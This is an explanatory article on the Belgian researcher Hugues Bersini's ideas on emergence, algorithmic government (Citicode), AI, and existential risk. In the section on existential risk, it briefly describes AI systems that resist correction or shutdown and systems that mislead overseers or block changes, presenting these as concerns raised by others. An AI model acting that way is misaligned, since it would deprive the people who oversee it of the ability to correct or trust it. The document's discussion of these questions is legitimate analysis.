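1. An emergent phenomenon needs a group of natural objects that interact in a non-linear way, so that their joint effect is more than the sum of their separate effects. The result can have different descriptions at different scales.
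2. A "mechanical observer", not a human one, must register the large-scale result. To do so, it has to combine what happens over time, over space or both.
3. This observer must select the result because of the adaptive advantage it brings.
4. Selection for adaptive advantage is natural selection, which acts on living things. Emergence therefore belongs only to biology.

One of his examples, the short paths of ants, illustrates the conditions. Ants leave scent on their way to food and follow the scent of others. They return sooner along a short route, so scent builds up there faster and attracts more ants, although no ant has compared the routes. Colonies that feed efficiently tend to leave more offspring, so natural selection favours the behaviour because of the short path it produces. A whirlpool also has many interacting parts and a visible shape, but it would fail the third condition because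 nothing in nature preserves it for its shape.

Bersini also counts flocks of birds and a cell's maximum consumption of nutrients as "strongly emergent". His use of the term is unusual, because many philosophers reserve it for wholes with causal powers that nobody could derive from the parts, even in principle. His three conditions do not require such powers, so an ant trail can meet them even if the behaviour of the individual ants explains it completely.

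He illustrates the argument with a computer experiment in which a society of agents evolves a way of coordinating through marks they leave in their surroundings, much like the ants' scent. The behaviour spreads because it is adaptive. The experiment shows that the three conditions can occur together, but it cannot show that scientists should reserve the word "emergence" for such cases. It also raises a difficulty for the title, because the agents are software. Either they only model a biological process, or selection can produce emergence outside biology too.

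Bich (2012) offers a rival account in *Complex emergence and the living organization*, from the same issue of *Synthese*, which Bersini co-edited. Bich bases emergence on how a living system is organised and keeps the observer that Bersini wants to remove. On this view, an observer picks out the relevant elements at each level and builds a model of each, and emergence concerns the relations between those models. Bich treats "downward causation", the supposed influence of a whole on its parts, as a problem of how the descriptions interact and not as a force in nature.

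Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) also look to biology's organisation for what makes it special, but they focus on a property called "closure". Roughly, this means that the parts of an organism maintain one another. For example, the heart supplies the lungs with blood, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen. They argue that closure can be irreducibly biological only if living systems have emergent causal powers, which is a stronger requirement than any of Bersini's. No reply from him to either account turned up.

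The main disagreement is over whether a system's history matters. Suppose two cells are identical, but one has ancestors and the other came together by chance a moment ago. Under Bersini's conditions, only the first has an emergent metabolism, because natural selection played no part in the second. An account based on organisation would treat them alike, which seems more natural because both work in exactly the same way. But in Bich's version, the answer depends partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system, and Bersini set out to avoid that subjectivity.

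Definitions of life show a similar split. Some require evolution by natural selection, while others require only that a system produce and maintain itself. Varela helped found the second tradition, but Bersini is closer to the first, at least on emergence.

### Other books

Bersini's remaining books include *Informatique et Cinéma* (Ellipses), on computing and film, and *Haro sur la compétition* (Presses universitaires de France), an attack on competition. He has also published two works that mix science and fiction, *Le Tamagotchi de Mme Yen* and *Le dernier fado de l'androïde*, both with Le Pommier.

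## What has he argued in public about algorithms and AI?

Bersini's main public argument is that algorithms should run more of public life, provided citizens help design them. He made this argument to a Senate audience in September 2018, in slides titled *La gouvernance algorithmique*, whose subtitle means "for the people, by the people". His book *Algocratie*, whose subtitle translates as "are we going to give power to algorithms?", followed in 2023. The French entrepreneur Gilles Babinet wrote the preface.

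### Government by algorithm

In the 2018 slides, Bersini argued that the world has become so complex that people are losing control of it, which brings environmental, economic and social dangers, and that voters everywhere distrust politicians. He also said that computers have become far more powerful and are now in almost everything. He therefore proposed that software should restrict people's freedom in ways that they accept and that benefit everyone. He called this "un big brother soft(ware) et bienveillant", a benevolent Big Brother made of software. His examples included public transport, energy use, access to education, predictive policing and smart contracts, which are agreements that a program carries out automatically.

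In a lecture at the Moroccan university UM6P on 22 February 2023, he divided algorithms into those that advise people and those that constrain them. *Algocratie*, a summary of the lecture (Erraji, 2023), mentions GPS navigation, Netflix recommendations, banks' assessments of customers and the management of Covid vaccination. A driver can ignore the GPS and a viewer can ignore Netflix's recommendations, but a customer whom the bank's program rates as a poor risk may not get a loan. A program can also do both, since the bank's rating is advice to the employee who reads it and a constraint on the customer.

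A driver who takes the car saves a little time while other people put up with the traffic and fumes, so advice to take the tram works only on those willing to lose out for others. If everyone has to follow the same rule, nobody is at a disadvantage for cooperating. In Bersini's similar energy example, software in a "smart grid" might delay a water heater until there is more wind power. He wanted such systems to balance comfort at home against responsibility for the environment.

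He gave more detail about transport. His example was Joynjoyn, a start-up that planned trips combining several means of transport. He wanted to reconcile "personal interest and social harmony" in a single cost function, a formula that gives every possible trip a number so that the program can choose the lowest. He listed about twenty factors, including speed, fares, parking, accident risk, theft, weather and pollution, but no formula. A simple one would be

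total cost = cost to the traveller + w × cost to others

where w is the weight that the program gives to other people. With invented numbers, it would work like this:

1. The car takes 25 minutes and costs €4 in fuel and parking. Its traffic and pollution cost other people €5.
2. A tram and a shared bicycle take 35 minutes, cost €2.50 and impose €0.50 on others.
3. If a minute of the traveller's time is worth 20 cents, the car costs the traveller €9 and the tram €9.50. With w = 0, the program chooses the car.
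4. With w = 1, the totals are €14 for the car and €10 for the tram, so the program chooses the tram.

The choice switches when 9 + 5w = 9.5 + 0.5w, which gives a w of about 0.11. Computation can't determine the right value for w, because it depends on how much people think they owe one another. An app could use the same formula to advise people by listing the tram first, or the city could use the totals to constrain them by deciding which streets to close to cars.

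### Who writes the code

In 2018 Bersini wanted three groups to develop such software together: neutral experts recognised by their peers, citizens chosen by lot, and elected politicians to handle "ideological conflicts". In the transport example, the experts might estimate the pollution and the citizens might discuss w, and the politicians would step in if the citizens could not agree. The code would be completely open. His model was GitHub, where programmers publish software and improve it together.

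By the time of the Moroccan lecture, he had named the project Citicode. He made much the same proposal on 17 November 2025, in a farewell talk at FARI's annual conference. According to Hannaert and Jousset in *AI, Robots, & Us*, he said that the algorithms governing daily life should be "numerical commons", and he added specialists in the relevant field to his list of people who should design them. His examples were Covid vaccination systems and QR codes, school admissions, mobility in Brussels and local energy communities. The Covid QR code is the clearest example of a constraint, because people without a valid one were refused entry.

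The strongest objection concerns democratic legitimacy. The philosopher John Danaher stated it clearly in a 2016 paper on the threat of algocracy. His argument is roughly this:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if they can take part in the decisions and understand how those decisions come about.
2. Government by algorithm reduces both participation and understanding.
3. It therefore threatens legitimacy, even when the decisions themselves are good.

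The last point applies directly to Bersini's case, which depends largely on good results. Opacity also does practical harm. A 2018 review in La Vie des idées of Frank Pasquale's book on the "black box society" describes how people lose access to the information they need to defend themselves against decisions. Someone who does not know why a bank refused a loan can hardly show that the bank made a mistake.

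Citicode addresses participation fairly well, but whether it helps citizens understand the code depends on the type of program. Anyone can check the transport formula with a pencil, but a neural network may contain billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and publishing them would not tell a citizen why it reached a decision. One of Bersini's 2018 examples was a neural network that recommends products, which he used to illustrate the "extraordinary predictive power" of algorithms. No statement was found in which he says that only readable code should be allowed to constrain people, though his later criticism of neural networks suggests this view.

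Participation is also slow. In a book reviewed in La Vie des idées (2024), the American researcher David Robinson asked how to involve more people in the design of algorithms. His main case is the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, which took about ten years of argument to settle. Ten years may be reasonable for kidneys, but a city could not take that long over every program it uses.

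Bersini also worried about who owns the algorithms. Grimonpont (2022), in *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes*, had already used the same French word to warn against private platforms that organise social and political life. Bersini gave a similar warning in his 2018 slides about Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, where he saw talent, technology and data concentrated. He recommended open data, training for politicians and citizens, and more experts inside government. In 2025 he warned of a growing fusion of algorithmic and political power, which differs sharply in tone from the idea of a benevolent Big Brother. He may have become more wary of the state, but a set of slides and a one-paragraph summary are too little evidence to show that he changed his mind.

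### "Conscious" and "unconscious" AI

Bersini came to AI through an interest in industrial accidents. He told LeBlanc, who interviewed him for the life-sciences site BioVox, that he had wanted to understand disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to help human operators make better decisions, which explains the subject of his doctoral thesis. The interview is undated, but LeBlanc refers to news from October 2018 as "last month", so it probably appeared that November.

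In the interview he divided AI into "conscious" and "subconscious" systems, a distinction he later developed in a text for talks to French business audiences. The accounting and consulting firm TGS France hosted the talks in Lille, Nantes, Le Havre and Angers in May and June 2023. As Bersini uses the words in *Retour vers demain*, neither kind of AI has feelings or awareness. In "conscious" AI, people break a task into steps and write their own expertise into the program. "Unconscious" AI learns from huge numbers of examples or by trial and error, without anyone spelling out the rules. He compared the two with the slow, deliberate thinking and the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in humans.

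Bersini argues that AI differs from human intelligence in how it handles the unexpected. A person who is driving out of habit and meets a blocked road starts to think consciously, looks for a similar situation and tries another way. He wrote in 2023 that unconscious AI never examines its own behaviour in this way or asks for human help, and that engineers respond to hard cases by giving it more data.

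In 2018, Bersini used AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as his example of unconscious AI. He said it had learned by playing against itself, with "no need for any human expertise". That is true of a later version, AlphaGo Zero, but the program that beat Lee had first trained on human games.

He used two thought experiments to argue that good conversation does not prove intelligence. In his own, a server stores every conversation people have ever had by message, and a program answers each question with the most frequent reply, so "How are you?" gets "not bad, and you?" Bersini admitted that the program might fool someone for a while but that a question about today's date would expose it. The other is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a prisoner who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by looking them up in an enormous manual. His correspondent thinks the prisoner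 speaks Chinese, but the prisoner understands nothing. Searle's critics reply that the whole system of prisoner and manual might understand Chinese, even if the prisoner does not.

However, language models do not work much like a table of stored replies. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ twenty-word strings. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to store, so a program that answers new questions well must have learned patterns that carry over from old ones. Bersini's example shows that a conversation test can be misleading, but not that language models merely retrieve what people have already said.

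He nevertheless called deep learning an "obese parrot" obsessed with plagiarism. His more careful complaint was that it can predict without advancing science. If a physicist filled the world with cameras and trained a network to predict the next image from the earlier ones, the predictions might be perfect, but physicists would have learned nothing. He credited this concern to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky, and he clearly sympathized with it.

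His remedy was to combine the two kinds of AI. He argued that a network shouldn't have to rediscover Ohm's law to predict an electric current, when an engineer can build the law in and leave the network to learn the deviations. This makes sense where people know the law and have little data, but it is more doubtful as a general policy. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that methods that use more computation to learn have repeatedly beaten those that rely on built-in human knowledge in AI's history. Language models learned grammar without linguists' rules, and they translate much better than the programs that used those rules.

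### How his claims about AI have aged

In 2018 Bersini said that AI still lacked "embodiment", a connection between its data processing and its interactions with the world. He described the systems of the time as "interesting subsystems that work well for specific tasks", but saw "no reason" why this should not change and expected AI to go on outperforming people. By late 2026 a single model can write software, interpret images and work through a long task on its own, often one that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The narrowness he described has largely gone, but these models still act mostly through software, so his point about the physical world holds up better.

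He also said in 2018 that such a program cannot explain itself, and asked who would be accountable for its mistakes. This was one of the dangers he took most seriously. Models can now generate explanations of their answers on request, but these may not match what produced the answers. In 2023 he thought researchers would probably understand the networks better with time. They have made progress, but nowhere near enough to settle the question of accountability.

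Of Bersini's arguments, his comparison of language models to parrots has held up worst. Models now do much of what he said in 2023 that unconscious AI never did, such as working through problems in steps, checking their drafts and asking the user about unclear instructions. They have also produced new mathematics. By 2026 they had helped to solve several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and computer proof checkers had confirmed some of the solutions. A model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written yet. The use of proof checkers does give Bersini's view some support, since they work by explicit logical rules, much like the AI he calls "conscious".

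Bersini's short book *L'Intelligence artificielle peut-elle engendrer des artistes authentiques ?* (Académie royale de Belgique, 2020) is about whether AI can produce authentic artists. According to the publisher's description, AI will not soon count as an artist if people continue to deny that it has lived emotion, first-person experience and roots in society. A better song would not answer this objection, because the doubt is about whether anyone is behind the song.

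### Is he a sceptic of AI hype?

Bersini has used the parrot remark and the Chinese room to question whether AI understands anything. In 2023 he also warned that learning from raw data doesn't make a program objective, since bias in the data often replaces the programmer's bias. (This is also an objection to the predictive policing he had listed in 2018, because a program that learns from arrest records may send police back to wherever they already made the most arrests.) In 2025 he called for restraint in the use of large language models because of their environmental impact.

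But the text for TGS France ends by presenting AI as the "last resort" for a world too complex for human leaders alone. He called it an "infallible doctor", an "irreproachable driver" and the "best decision-maker", and said it could find the most effective remedies for inequality, climate change and economic crises. These claims were greatly exaggerated in 2023, when no medical AI was infallible and self-driving cars still had accidents. Even a perfect forecast would not settle who should pay for a climate policy, for the same reason that a computer cannot determine w.

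Bersini said in the same text that AI understood very little and that it could put the world back on track. The two views are compatible if AI can perform well without understanding, which is how he read Searle. "Sceptic of hype" is a poor description of him, because he doubted AI's intelligence much more than its usefulness.

There is little evidence of what he argued in 2024. His talk for the Fondation d'Arenberg was called "Le grand remplacement: quand l'IA neuronale dévore tout sur son passage" ("The great replacement: when neural AI devours everything in its path"). It was probably about neural networks displacing other kinds of AI, but only the title is available. The Royal Academy's book on generative AI by Macq, Piérer D'Ieteren and colleagues covers how AI works, education, the economy and the law, and includes a critical look at ChatGPT. The ChatGPT part would suit Bersini, but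 the publisher's description does not list who wrote each part, so its criticisms cannot safely be attributed to him.

### Has he dismissed existential risk?

The search found no direct statement by Bersini about human extinction from AI or humans losing control of it, and none in which he calls a particular fear of AI exaggerated. The latest public remarks found are from November 2025.

Two of his phrases could be mistaken for warnings about AI. In the 2018 slides, "perte de contrôle" ("loss of control") refers to a world too complex for its governments. In 2023 he wrote that our era is "threatened with extinction", but he meant by threats such as climate change, inequality and terrorism, and he saw AI as a way to help.

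Bersini's silence on extinction risk in 2023 is weak evidence of his views. The best-known statement on the subject, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", came out on 30 May 2023, two weeks after the first of his French talks. Cristianini's *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* quotes the statement in full.

Gary Marcus, an American critic of AI hype, answered directly in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), saying he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because "the scenarios are not that concrete". Cristianini, a professor of AI, also wanted the signatories to be more specific. Those who take the risk seriously reply that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, since being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal. This argument has become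 easier to make concrete since 2023, because AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, said in September 2026 that humanity was losing control and called for safeguards, according to Boursorama's *On perd le contrôle* (2026).

Bersini did not use his parrot to argue against existential risk. It would be a weak argument to say that a program cannot be dangerous because it understands nothing, since the risk depends on what a system can do and what it aims at. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

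Bersini's hopes for AI are harder to reconcile with these worries than his doubts are. In 2023, he listed "la prise de contrôle de nos vies" (taking control of our lives), for the sake of social harmony and a peaceful world, among the things AI could do for society. The physician and essayist Laurent Alexandre took nearly the opposite view in a 2026 interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, saying that AI might govern better than politicians but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. Bersini's safeguard, public control of the code, could work for a formula like the one for transport, which people can read and change. It would not be enough for a system that could mislead its overseers or prevent them from changing it, a case he does not seem to have discussed.

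His colleagues have been more explicit. Ruidant (2023), in *Fascinante, l'IA va bouleverser la recherche et la société !*, interviewed three researchers for the June 2023 magazine of the research fund FNRS. Marco Dorigo, Bersini's co-director at IRIDIA, had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing the most powerful AI. He considered AI potentially dangerous without control but thought it illusory to try to block it, and saw the letter as a way to alert politicians and the public. Mauro Birattari, also of IRIDIA, saw no "enormous problem" ahead, but he was talking about obstacles to progress, not danger. Mickael Randour, of the University of Mons, came closest to Bersini when he said that people do not understand well enough how AI reaches its decisions. Ruidant did not interview Bersini, whose views cannot be inferred from Dorigo's signature.
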